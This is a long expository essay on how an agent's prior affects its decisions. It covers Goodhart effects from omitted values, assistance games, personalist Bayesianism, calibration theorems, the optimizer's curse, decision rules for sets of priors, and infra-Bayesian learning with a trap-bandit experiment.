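In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021), Armstrong divides variables into three groups: those that are valuable roughly in proportion to their amount, those that are necessary, such as the existence of conscious minds, and those that are disastrous if they become negative. A prior that misjudges how many variables belong to each group tends to do little harm, but one that leaves a variable out, or treats a necessary one as merely valuable, can be ruinous because the agent may sacrifice that variable for something else. Armstrong also argues that any good reason for using a worst-case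 rule could be built into the utility functions instead, though he admits this is not fully proven. The agent could then weigh the danger against other losses, whereas a strict worst-case rule can give up any amount of ordinary value for a tiny chance of improving the worst case.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies omission in a similar model, where resources are limited and an agent's objective includes only some of the attributes people value. It proves that if the agent's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the agent could reduce it further to gain more of something its objective includes.

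Whether this leaves people worse off depends on the shape of the utility function and where they start. In an example from the philosopher Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, utility is x + y and the agent can reach any non-negative pair with 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. Maximising x alone gives x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, which is worse than starting from (3, 3) but better than starting from (2, 2). Neth shows that people are sure to end up worse off if the objective omits something so important that no achievable gain elsewhere could make up for minimising it. That condition resembles the fragility Armstrong wants to write into the prior.

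### Asking questions

John Maxwell, in the comments on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, points out that a broad prior gives an agent reason to ask people what they want. Suppose the gardener thinks her friend is equally likely to want flowers or vegetables, and scores 1 for planting the right one and 0 for the wrong one. Without asking, her expected score is 0.5. A phone call would raise it to 1, so calling is worthwhile if the effort takes less than 0.5 off her score. If she were 99% sure of flowers, the call would raise her expected score by only 0.01. An overconfident prior can therefore lead her to favour the wrong plan and leave her little reason to check it.

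Maxwell compares the initial prior to a net with the true utility function somewhere inside. The agent tightens the net by asking questions, and it can stop asking once the remaining hypotheses agree about everything likely to come up soon. In an unfamiliar situation the hypotheses will probably disagree again, and the agent goes back to asking questions.

Researchers have built assistants on this principle using assistance games, in which a person and an assistant share a reward function that the assistant doesn't fully know at first. *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports that people rated one such assistant nearly as helpful as a human expert. But the assistant needs a model of how people respond to its actions, and it could perform poorly if that model is wrong. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) tests this case with an assistant whose internal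 model of the user differs from the simulated user it faces.

### Vetoes and outvoting

Maxwell also thinks that the true utility function need not be in the hypothesis class. It is enough if, whenever our actual preferences would rule out a plan, at least one hypothesis in the class would too. Suppose the friend is allergic to lilies, a possibility the gardener has never considered. If one of her hypotheses is that the friend dislikes strong scents, that hypothesis rules out lilies, so she can avoid them without knowing about the allergy.

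Demski replies that an agent maximising expected utility doesn't reject a plan merely because it would be bad under one hypothesis. Suppose a plan gains 0.1 on hypotheses with a total weight of 95% and loses 1 on the remaining 5%. The expected gain is 0.095 and the expected loss is 0.05, so the agent goes ahead, and the hypotheses on which the plan loses are, in Demski's word, "out-voted".

Maxwell answers that if even one plausible hypothesis rated a plan very badly, it would be worth asking about the plan first. Demski agrees that uncertainty leads the agent to investigate, but expects diminishing returns. The evidence within reach may not separate the remaining hypotheses, and the agent shouldn't use unlimited resources, such as those of a whole galaxy, to get more. At some point it will stop asking and optimise the mixture of hypotheses that is left. Plans similar to ones people have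 already judged will score fairly well on every remaining hypothesis. But there are many more unfamiliar plans, and their scores vary more between hypotheses, so a powerful search may well find one that scores extremely well on most hypotheses and terribly on a few.

Demski claims that a weight below one half may guarantee the true utility function nothing. Armstrong replies that this holds only if the function is roughly linear in resources, and that if it falls steeply when a key variable is lost, the agent will probably limit the damage. The case of the single stiff variable suggests that this isn't enough when most of the weight is on hypotheses that don't need the variable. Demski would rather rely on the fact that hypotheses with substantial weight all have to fit the same evidence. That should make it hard to satisfy most of them while completely frustrating another, but Demski doubts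 that this is quite enough either.

One could also change how the agent combines hypotheses, so that a very low score on one can rule out a plan even if the plan scores well on the others. Demski mentions multiplying the utilities, each raised to the power of its weight, so that a plan scoring zero on any hypothesis scores zero overall. Maxwell considers forbidding any plan with at least a 5% chance of falling below some threshold, but dislikes having to choose two arbitrary numbers. Both rules depend on where each utility function's zero or threshold is set, whereas maximising expected utility requires only a common scale. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the same problem when planning for the worst case, where moving an arbitrary zero point could change which action the robot chose.

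## The view that a prior need only express one's own beliefs

Some Bayesians think a person's prior need only express that person's beliefs. On this personalist view, which the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti and the American statistician Leonard Savage developed, a probability is one person's degree of belief. Personalists hold that someone whose prior expresses their beliefs can do no better than maximise expected utility using it.

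### Beliefs as betting odds

Savage argued for this view in a 1959 lecture to statisticians, which opens *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* by Savage, Bartlett and colleagues (1962). He defines a person's probability for an event through the odds the person would barely be willing to offer on it. Suppose the gardener would pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if a seed sprouts, and 50 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. Someone can sell her both for $1.10, and she will lose 10 cents whether or not the seed sprouts, because exactly one ticket pays. People are coherent if they accept no combination of bets that is sure to lose. De Finetti and Savage showed that a coherent person's odds come from exactly one probability distribution.

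Savage's 1954 book brought in utilities as well. If someone's preferences among acts meet certain conditions, that person chooses as if maximising expected utility, with a single probability distribution and a utility function that is fixed except for its zero and unit. For example, the preferences must rank all acts, and a choice between two acts must not depend on circumstances in which both have the same result. Because the prior is derived from the person's preferences, it must match them.

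A similar result holds for someone who cares only about accuracy. Suppose a forecaster who gives an event a probability of q pays a penalty of (1 − q)² if it happens and q² if it doesn't. If her degree of belief is b, she expects a penalty of b(1 − q)² + (1 − b)q², which is smallest when q = b. In *A Theory of Epistemic Risk*, Babic assumes a scoring rule with this property and argues that the choice of prior reflects attitudes to different kinds of error. Someone who wants to be equally inaccurate whether a hypothesis is true or false starts from 0.5 if both errors seem equally bad to her, and from a different probability if they don't (0.42 in one of Babic's examples).

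These guarantees apply to every coherent person. The gardener expects to do best with her prior of 0.5, and her neighbour expects to do best with 0.3. Neither can tell from these guarantees whose prior will lead to smaller losses.

### What the complete class theorem adds

The statistician Abraham Wald linked good decisions to priors without starting from belief. He compared decision rules by how well they do under each hypothesis. One rule dominates another if it does at least as well under every hypothesis and better under at least one. A rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it. With one test seed, the gardener has four possible rules, and the table gives the expected utility of each.

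| Rule | If the packet is sound | If it is stale | Priors on "sound" for which it is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always sow | 1 | 0 | above 0.90 |
| Sow only if the test seed sprouts | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.37 to 0.90 |
| Always buy | 0.70 | 0.70 | below 0.37 |
| Sow only if the test seed fails | 0.76 | 0.14 | none |

The second rule dominates the last. The other three are admissible, and each is best for some prior. Wald's complete class theorems show that every admissible rule is best for some prior, given strong compactness and continuity assumptions that a small problem like this one satisfies. *Admissibility is Bayes Optimality with Infinitesimals* (Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser, 2021) extends this result to problems that don't meet those assumptions by allowing priors with infinitely small weights.

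Anyone who avoids dominated rules therefore acts as if they had a prior, but that prior may be terrible. The rule of always sowing ignores the test seed and scores 0 if the packet is stale. It is still admissible because no other rule does as well if the packet is sound, and by the theorem some prior, such as 0.95, makes it best. A rule can also be best for some prior without being admissible. Someone certain that the packet is sound will be indifferent between two plans whose results differ only if it is stale, even if one is clearly worse in that case.

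Lindley (1990) argues in *The 1988 Wald Memorial Lectures* that Wald left out coherence, and that adding it leads to the Bayesian view. Admissibility is assessed one problem at a time. The gardener might pay 90 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the packet is sound, then sell an identical ticket for 20 cents. Refusing doesn't dominate either deal, since each makes money under one of the hypotheses, but together they lose her 70 cents whether or not the packet is sound. Coherence requires her to use the same prior for both deals, but she can still choose which one.

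### When different priors lead to the same choice

Personalists don't think this freedom makes science arbitrary. According to Savage's lecture, the objectivity we enjoy in practice comes from the tendency of different opinions to converge as evidence accumulates. In 1963 Savage and the psychologists Ward Edwards and Harold Lindman described when this happens, calling it the principle of stable estimation. A person can replace their actual prior with a flat one and get nearly the same posterior if the data strongly favour a small range of values, the actual prior is nearly flat within that range, and it is not enormously higher anywhere else.

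The last condition prevents a strong prior opinion from overwhelming the data. Let α be the posterior odds, under a flat prior, that the value lies outside the favoured range. If the actual prior is nowhere more than θ times its lowest height within the range, the odds under that prior are at most θα. For example, if α is 1/10,000 and θ is 100, the odds are at most 1/100. One can check this condition without knowing the prior exactly.

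Suppose the gardener and her neighbour are estimating the germination rate of a new variety, and each will sow it if their estimate is above 0.5. Both use a Beta prior, a standard choice for an unknown rate. A Beta(a, b) prior has mean a/(a + b), and after s successes in n trials the mean becomes (a + s)/(a + b + n). The gardener starts with Beta(1,1), which is flat, and the neighbour with Beta(2,8), which has mean 0.2.

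If 6 of the first 10 seeds sprout, the gardener's estimate is 7/12, or 0.58, and the neighbour's is 8/20, or 0.40, so only the gardener sows. If 600 of the first 1,000 sprout, their estimates are 0.600 and 0.596, and both sow. If the proportion stays at 60%, the neighbour's estimate passes 0.5 after 30 seeds. At 51%, it would take 300 seeds, because more evidence is needed when the true proportion is close to the threshold for sowing.

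The neighbour's prior isn't level in the range best supported by the larger sample. Its height falls by a factor of almost five between rates of 0.55 and 0.65. But this moves the estimate by only about 0.004, a quarter of the posterior's standard deviation. The conditions for stable estimation are therefore sufficient, but not necessary, for agreement on a decision like this one.

More data does not always remove a prior's influence. *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986) gives counterexamples that involve estimating the centre of a distribution whose shape is also unknown.

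Evidence about facts also doesn't settle which losses to use. Abraham and Cadre (2004), in *Asymptotic Global Robustness in Bayesian Decision Theory*, consider a dam that costs 10 for every metre of height, plus 100 for every metre by which the highest water exceeds it. They treat this formula as approximate and allow a range of similar loss functions. With 100 simulated water levels, the best height is 4.5 metres under the original formula, but anywhere from 2.7 to 7.7 metres under the others. More data would hardly narrow this range. It would still be about 5 metres wide if they knew the distribution of water levels exactly.

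### The prior on paper and the prior in the head

Demski objects that the personalist argument defends the beliefs a person really has, while any actual calculation uses a prior that somebody has written down. Personalists concede much of this. Savage says that the theory describes an idealised person who never makes mistakes, and that real people find it hard to state precise odds on, say, whether a keg of nails meets an industrial standard. He compares such odds to the price at which someone would sell their car, which is also vague, though economists can't do without prices. Others conclude that a set of priors represents vague beliefs better than a single prior does.

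The statisticians Smith and Rigat distinguish the prior used in an analysis from the "genuine" prior, which a person would arrive at with enough time and skill. They derive conditions under which the posteriors from these two priors are close when there are many observations. This answers Demski in the cases where stable estimation works, since a rough version of one's beliefs is then good enough. It is little help to someone who must act on a few observations, or whose evidence is ambiguous, as when a friend's past planting leaves it unclear what the friend wants.

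### A forecaster who is certain of being calibrated

Calibration is a way to test beliefs against the world. If a forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days they gave a 30% chance of rain. The test is easy to pass, since a forecaster can do so by announcing the long-run average every day. *On Individual Risk* (2014) describes the simplest version as a minimal "sanity check".

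In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid (1982) proved that a coherent forecaster who learns each day's outcome before making the next forecast must be certain that, in the long run, the average forecast will match the frequency of the event. The same holds for any infinite selection of days, provided that whoever selects them decides whether to include each day before seeing its outcome. The proof relies on the forecaster expecting the outcome minus the forecast to be zero on average, given everything known the evening before. By the forecaster's own probabilities, the errors therefore mostly cancel, and their total after n days is typically no larger than about √n/2, so the average error shrinks towards zero.

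Suppose that each evening a forecaster names a temperature that they think the next day's maximum is equally likely to exceed or not. To the forecaster, whether the maximum exceeds it is like the toss of a fair coin. If it does so on 80 of the first 100 days, the forecaster has seen something to which their own beliefs gave a probability of less than one in a billion. But the temperature named for day 101 already takes that record into account, so adjusting it again to correct for the record would be incoherent.

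Dawid finds it hard to accept that a coherent forecaster must give probability zero to being miscalibrated. Real forecasters are often miscalibrated, and nobody sensible gives probability zero to something that happens often. He therefore recommends holding one's own probabilities as tentatively as those of a statistical program, and changing or replacing them if their record is poor. He admits that this is incoherent and not guaranteed to produce better forecasts.

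Joseph Kadane, in a comment published with Dawid's paper, doubts that anyone has the kind of prior the theorem describes. To state such a prior, a forecaster would have to list every possible future observation and discovery and say how each would change the forecasts. Someone who had done so would already have decided how to respond to a bad record, and no finite record contradicts a claim about the infinite long run. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) adds that coherent people need not expect to be calibrated if they don't learn the outcomes. *The calibration question* (1984) rejects long-run frequencies as a standard and proposes a definition of calibration that every coherent set of opinions meets. But a test that every coherent set of opinions passes gives no reason to rely on one prior over another.

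Dawid had left open whether some prior could be calibrated whatever happened. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that no prior can be, using an example in which the chance of rain depends on the forecast. If the forecast chance x is at most 1/2, the real chance is x + 1/2. If x is higher, the real chance is 1 − x. It then rains on 80% of the days with a forecast of 30%, and on 30% of the days with a forecast of 70%.

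Gordon Belot's *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (2013) argues that such failures are the rule. In its proof, two players take turns extending a record of snowy and snowless days, each adding as many days as they like. One player makes it snow whenever the forecast chance of snow is below 50% and keeps it dry otherwise, until the forecaster's average error is large. Whatever the other player does, the first can repeat this again and again, so the forecaster never becomes calibrated. Topologists call a set of sequences negligible when a player can always keep the record out of it in this way. Every Bayesian is certain of becoming calibrated, although the set of sequences on which they do so is negligible in this sense. Belot's *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013) makes a similar charge about convergence to the truth, and says that such theorems make a kind of arrogance compulsory.

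"Typical" in the topological sense does not mean probable, and real weather doesn't respond to forecasts as the weather in these constructions does. Belot accepts that a practical statistician has no special problem here. He is arguing against the claim that rationality requires coherent beliefs and updating by Bayes' rule. Some Bayesians avoid the charge by giving up countable additivity, the rule that extends the addition of probabilities to infinitely many events, because they can then doubt that their opinions will converge. Nielsen and Stewart argue in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* that other critics have misread Belot and that a more compelling version of his argument is available.

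A forecaster can be calibrated without any prior by choosing forecasts partly at random. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that this works for every sequence of outcomes. Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, gives a short proof that treats forecasting as a game against a rainmaker, who decides the weather. A forecaster who knew the rainmaker's strategy could be nearly calibrated by announcing the resulting chance of rain each day, suitably rounded. By the minimax theorem, if a player in a finite game has a good enough reply to each strategy of the opponent, and players may randomise, then the player also has a single strategy that is good enough against all of them. The forecaster can therefore guarantee an expected calibration error of at most 1/N after N³ days, for example 0.1 after 1,000 days and 0.01 after a million. The guarantee fails if the rainmaker sees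 each day's random choice before deciding on the weather.

Calibrated forecasts may still contain very little information. If it rains every second day, a constant forecast of 50% is perfectly calibrated. But people who act on calibrated forecasts get, on average, the results they expected. If they wear sunglasses whenever the forecast chance of rain is 10%, it will rain on about a tenth of those days.

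### The optimizer's curse

Without calibration, people can be disappointed in a predictable direction, especially by the options that look best. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) imagine three options that are all worth zero. An analyst estimates the value of each, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. None of the estimates is biased, but the highest is 0.85 on average, so anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed by that much. With ten such options, the expected disappointment is 1.54. It is smaller when the true values are further apart, as Smith and Winkler confirmed in a 2007 correction to their simulations.

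They recommend using Bayes' rule to adjust the estimates. Suppose the true values vary around zero with a standard deviation of τ, and the errors have a standard deviation of 1 as before. The expected value of an option, given its estimate, is then the estimate multiplied by τ²/(τ² + 1). If τ is 1, the analyst should halve every estimate. The highest of three estimates is then 1.20 on average, and the true value of that option is 0.60 on average, which matches the halved estimate.

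A correct prior removes the bias completely because the adjusted values are right on average for every possible set of estimates. Picking the winner uses only those estimates, so it can't reintroduce a bias. A prior that is merely coherent doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the analyst believes that τ is 3 when it is really 1. The adjustment then multiplies each estimate by 0.9, and the winner appears to be worth 1.08 on average, which is 0.48 more than its true average of 0.6. The analyst will therefore often choose it over a safe alternative worth 0.8.

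For this problem, a broad prior is no safer than a narrow one. The faulty prior in this example is too broad, and by allowing for very large true values it makes high estimates too easy to believe. A prior that is too narrow by the same factor, with τ at 1/3, multiplies the estimates by 0.1 and undervalues the winner by 0.48.

The analyst can learn τ by comparing many options. If the estimates have a standard deviation of about 1.4 and their errors have a standard deviation of 1, the true values must have a standard deviation of about 1 as well. Statisticians call this a hierarchical model, since it also puts a prior on the spread of the true values. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used this approach, as did an article its author co-wrote, which appeared a year after theirs. But an analyst who is certain that τ is 3 will not revise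 that belief, however many options turn out worse than estimated.

This is why Demski gave up the claim that Bayesian reasoning prevents predictable disappointment. Judged by one's own prior, the posterior expected value can't be predictably wrong, and Demski had thought that was enough. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* sets a stricter standard, that it must be impossible to improve the estimates by systematically raising or lowering them according to their size. A correct prior meets this standard. Without one, a Bayesian can see estimate after estimate turn out too high and still not correct the next, because updating does not guarantee calibration in general. If every hypothesis in the class is false, beliefs may even oscillate forever. Demski concludes that learning methods with a guarantee of calibration handle this kind of disappointment better, though they can't ensure that extreme estimates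 are accurate when similar cases have been rare.

A personalist can answer that someone who has seen a thousand estimates come out too high surely expects the next one to be too high as well, so a prior that rules this out was never an honest statement of their beliefs. This reply is fair, but it defends only priors that already allow for the ways they might be wrong, and Kadane argued that nobody can write such a prior down in full.

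## The view that one should decide with a set of priors

The gardener's prior that the packet was sound was 0.5 and her neighbour's was 0.3, and no evidence favoured either figure. Suppose she admits this and will say only that the chance is between 0.3 and 0.6. A personalist would ask her to settle on one number. Other philosophers and statisticians think she should decide using the whole range, because picking one number would add information that nobody has.

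### What a single number leaves out

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. There are no statistics on such bags, and no symmetry that would let us apply the principle of indifference, so a 54% chance that the next object is toothpaste seems no better supported than 18% or 91%. Clifton, in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, imagines a friend who puts the chance of rain at 0.50496847. Most people would find the last digits arbitrary, and Clifton argues that anyone who does has already accepted some imprecision and only has to decide how much. One reader replied that 0.5 is just as exact a number, and that the extra digits sound silly because they suggest far more evidence than anyone has.

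A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence it rests on. Someone who has seen a coin land heads in 50 of 100 tosses gives the next toss a 50% chance of heads, and so may someone who knows nothing about the coin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the usual defence of single probabilities: the two people will react differently to new evidence. One more head barely changes the first person's estimate but changes the second's much more. That is true, but it can't justify preferring to bet on the well-tested coin, since both bets have the same expected value.

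Daniel Ellsberg described a famous case of this preference in 1961. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single prior fits both choices, because the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the opposite. A set of priors in which the chance of blue ranges from 0 to 2/3 can fit both, if people judge each bet by its lowest chance of winning. That chance is 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, and 2/3 for "not red" and 1/3 for "not blue". Whether these choices are rational is disputed. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think they come from a habit, useful elsewhere, of suspecting that whoever offers a bet can influence the odds.

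The philosopher Isaac Levi used the term "credal set" for a set of distributions that represents someone's beliefs, and the statistician Peter Walley built a general theory around such sets. A credal set is usually closed and convex, meaning it contains its limits and every weighted average of its members. To learn from evidence, one updates each member by Bayes' rule. After one sprout, the gardener's range of 0.3 to 0.6 becomes 0.63 to 0.86.

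Robust Bayesian analysis, which the statistician James Berger championed from the 1980s, uses sets more modestly. Nobody can state a prior exactly, so the analyst repeats the calculation with every prior near the stated one and sees how much the answer changes. A common choice is all priors of the form (1 − ε)π + εq, where π is the stated prior, q is any distribution and ε is a small number such as 0.1. If all of them support the same decision, it doesn't matter which is right. Otherwise the analyst should think harder about the prior or collect more data. The gardener's posteriors lie on both sides of 0.7, above which sowing is better than buying, but testing one more seed would decide between them. If it sprouts, every posterior is at least 0.87 and she sows. If it fails, the range goes back to 0.3 to 0.6 and she buys. Levi and Walley see the range as more than a check on a rough prior,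 because it may be all that her evidence supports and she may have to act on it.

### Three rules that give three answers

Suppose there is no second seed to test. The gardener can also buy expensive seedlings, or sow half the bed with old seed and half with fresh. Sowing half and half scores slightly less than the average of sowing all old and all fresh, because she has to keep the two kinds apart.

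| Option | Utility if sound | Utility if stale | Expected utility over the set | Maximin | E-admissibility | Maximality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sow the old seeds | 1 | 0 | 0.63 to 0.86 | no | yes | yes |
| Buy fresh seeds | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | yes | yes | yes |
| Half and half | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.65 to 0.76 | no | no | yes |
| Buy seedlings | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | no | no | no |

Under maximin, she chooses the option whose lowest expected utility over the set is highest, so she buys fresh seeds. E-admissibility, the core of Levi's rule, allows any option that is best under at least one prior in the set, so she may sow or buy. Maximality, which Walley favoured, rejects an option only if one other option is better under every prior. Half and half is never best, since sowing beats it when the posterior is above 0.66 and buying beats it when the posterior is below 0.74, so E-admissibility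 excludes it. Maximality allows it because neither sowing nor buying beats it over the whole range.

Maximin can also require a choice that E-admissibility forbids. Suppose a coin's chance of heads may be anything from 0 to 1, and someone can choose $1 if it lands heads, $1 if it lands tails, or 45 cents for certain. Maximin requires the 45 cents, although under every prior one of the two bets has an expected value of at least 50 cents.

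The permissive rules may leave most of the decision unmade. Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes give an example in *Regret-Based Budgeted Decision Rules Under Severe Uncertainty* (2024) where maximality eliminates only one of five options, and in other problems it eliminates none. They propose rules that limit how many options remain, but a person who wants a single answer still needs another principle for choosing it.

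### Indecision

Elga thinks no rule for deciding with a set of priors is acceptable. Suppose the probability of rain tomorrow ranges from 10% to 80% across the set. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B, offered immediately afterwards, wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both brings in $5 whether or not it rains. Anyone with a single probability takes at least one of them, because A is worth taking below 60% and B above 40%. But E-admissibility and maximality allow one to refuse each bet, and maximin rules out both, since their lowest expected values are −$5 and −$7.50. Someone who decides this way avoids the sure losses that worried de Finetti, but can pass up a sure gain. Betting by the midpoint, 45%, would prevent this, but then evidence too vague to support a single probability would still determine exact betting odds.

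The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews several replies. Chandler, and also Sahlin and Weirich, described a rule for sets of priors that forbids refusing both bets, and Elga acknowledged this in an erratum. Bradley and Steele think that rule has odd results in other problems, and see nothing wrong with a rule that merely permits refusing both. A person can also avoid the problem by choosing a plan for both bets at the start. Taking both is worth $5 under every prior and refusing both is worth nothing, so all three rules reject the plan of refusing both. The problem arises only if the person reconsiders at each bet as though it were the only one.

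The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni accepts indecision on a much larger scale. *Permissive epistemology doesn’t imply precise credences / completeness / non-cluelessness* identifies the main premise of DiGiovanni's case, that we shouldn't narrow our beliefs arbitrarily. DiGiovanni applies it to altruists who want the best total consequences for everyone, including people in the distant future. They have never thought of many of the consequences of their actions, and they understand the others only in outline. Many precise guesses about the total would fit the evidence equally well, and which action is better depends on the guess. DiGiovanni concludes that such altruists have no impartial reason to prefer any action to any other, although other reasons, such as honesty or compassion, still apply.

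One could reply that the unknown good and bad effects cancel out. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing whether their net effect is good or bad is different from knowing that it is zero, since discovering one new effect should change what we expect of the rest. Others say that we have to choose anyway, so we may as well follow our best guess, but having to choose is not a reason to choose one option over another.

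*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* makes a stronger objection, that DiGiovanni claims too much. Someone who has reached no conclusion about a hard question may still reach one later, but DiGiovanni's position implies that nobody could realistically form a reasonable judgement, however carefully they investigated. This is an objection only to how wide the ranges are, not to using them. Even Bradley, whose thesis defends sets of priors and applies them to climate decisions, reaches largely negative conclusions about deciding under such severe uncertainty.

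### Where the set should end

If 0.5 is an arbitrary prior, so are the limits 0.3 and 0.6, and the gardener's decision now depends on two unsupported numbers instead of one. If her range had started at 0.4, her lowest posterior after the sprout would have been 0.73, and she would have sown under all three rules. Some defenders of sets let the limits themselves be vague. This is plausible as a description of belief, but it doesn't settle what she should do near the limits.

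The gardener could avoid choosing limits by allowing every prior from 0 to 1. Rinard, in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, objects that this prevents learning in some cases, including the gardener's. A prior of 0 stays at 0 after any number of sprouts, a prior of 1 stays at 1, and the posteriors from the priors in between still fill the interval. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Walley accepted that a set representing complete ignorance has little practical use, but pointed out that sets close to it can still lead to reasonable posteriors.

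Making the lowest prior in the set much smaller delays her decision only slightly, because it works much like the weight on the truth in the theorems about prediction. She still has to choose that prior, so using a set doesn't avoid the original problem.

### When evidence widens the range

Learning something can also widen a range, an effect philosophers call dilation. In an example by Roger White, someone knows nothing about a claim X. White writes whichever of X and not-X is true on the heads side of a fair coin and the other on the tails side, paints over the markings that show which side is heads, and tosses it. It lands with X showing. This means the coin landed heads exactly if X is true, so the chance of heads now equals the chance of X. If the chance of X could be anything from 0 to 1, so can the chance of heads, which was exactly 1/2 before the toss. The same thing happens if not-X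 shows.

White takes this as a sign that something is wrong with sets of priors. If a person knows that their range will be 0 to 1 whatever they see, they should apparently adopt that range already. Defenders reply that every prior in the set leads to a sensible update, and that dilation only reflects the differences between the priors. Someone who gives X a probability of 0.9 should treat seeing X as strong evidence of heads, and someone who gives X a probability of 0.1 should treat seeing it as strong evidence of tails.

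A person who decides by maximin over a set of priors can do worse by looking at free information. Suppose a ticket costs 40 cents and pays $1 on heads. Before seeing the coin, the person expects to gain 10 cents from the ticket under every prior. Afterwards the worst case is a loss of 40 cents, so the person refuses the ticket whichever side shows and forgoes the expected 10 cents. The statistician I. J. Good showed in 1967 that someone with a single prior never expects to lose by looking at free information.

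### Infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, has an update rule that avoids this loss. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) explains that when an observation rules out some possibilities, the agent carries forward the value its plan would have earned in them rather than simply discarding them.

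In the ticket example, let q be the probability of X under a given prior, and suppose the agent plans to buy the ticket whether X or not-X shows. Weighted by the probability of each case, buying is worth 0.5q − 0.2 dollars when X shows and 0.3 − 0.5q dollars when not-X shows. Once X has shown, the agent adds the second amount to the value of both buying and declining. Buying then totals 10 cents for every q, while declining totals 0.3 − 0.5q dollars, which is −20 cents when q is 1, so the agent buys as planned.

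The theory is mainly meant for a world too complicated for any hypothesis to describe completely. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the truth only has to fall inside one of the sets. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a car whose motion depends on physics and on its driver's whims. A hypothesis can specify how fast the car can accelerate without specifying what the driver will do. The agent scores each policy by its worst expected result within a hypothesis. It can then average these scores using ordinary weights on several hypotheses, or take the worst score across all of them.

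*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) studies how well an agent can learn in this way. In each of T rounds, the agent chooses an action, and an adversary then chooses any distribution of outcomes that the true hypothesis allows for that action. The adversary's choice can depend on everything that has happened so far. Regret is T times the best worst-case reward under the true hypothesis, minus the agent's total reward. This standard is more lenient than comparing the agent with someone who knows what the adversary will do.

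They prove that regret grows roughly as √T in two settings. One is the robust linear bandit, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among options whose possible results obey unknown linear constraints. The other is a task with finitely many states that the agent repeats in episodes, for which the best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, the new result lowers that bound from 10,000 to 1,000 over a million rounds. In both settings, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

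The guarantee is useful only if the agent has a true hypothesis that also rules out a lot. The hypothesis "anything may happen" is always true, but its worst case is so bad that a guarantee of doing at least that well is useless. Because each round or episode starts afresh, the bounds also don't cover actions that do permanent damage.

Appel and Kosoy didn't address computing time. Kosoy and Pathak's *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (October 2026) describes a learner for linear robust bandits that runs in polynomial time and has regret of roughly √T, the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. Actions and outcomes are points in a ball, and each hypothesis limits the average outcome by linear equations. The learner estimates these limits, plays the action with the best guaranteed reward under that estimate, and revises it once the outcomes stray too far from it.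 Small changes, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex (a triangle or its equivalent in more dimensions), make the problem NP-hard, so a fast general method almost certainly doesn't exist. Learning can be hard even when finding the best action for a known hypothesis is easy.

### The trap bandit experiment

In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues compared an infra-Bayesian agent with ordinary Bayesian ones. Each run offered two arms, one giving a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agents didn't know which was which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the better arm also occasionally caused a loss of 1,000. The reported regrets are consistent with a 1% chance of this loss per pull and runs of 100 pulls.

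All the agents gave equal weight to the two arrangements of the arms. The Bayesian agents also had a prior on the world being risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent put no weights on "safe" and "risky" and judged its options by the worse of the two. The table gives the results for agents that always took the option they currently rated highest.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
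|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 0.99 on risk | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 0.01 on risk | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 0.01 on risk | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The Bayesian with the wrong prior had almost no warning, because the better arm gives nearly the same reward in both kinds of world until the trap goes off. With a 1% chance per pull, the probability of at least one catastrophe in 100 pulls is about 63%. In the mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent stayed on the worse arm for almost every pull and lost 0.4 each time. Averaged over those worlds, the danger it avoided would have reduced its reward by only about 0.1 per pull.

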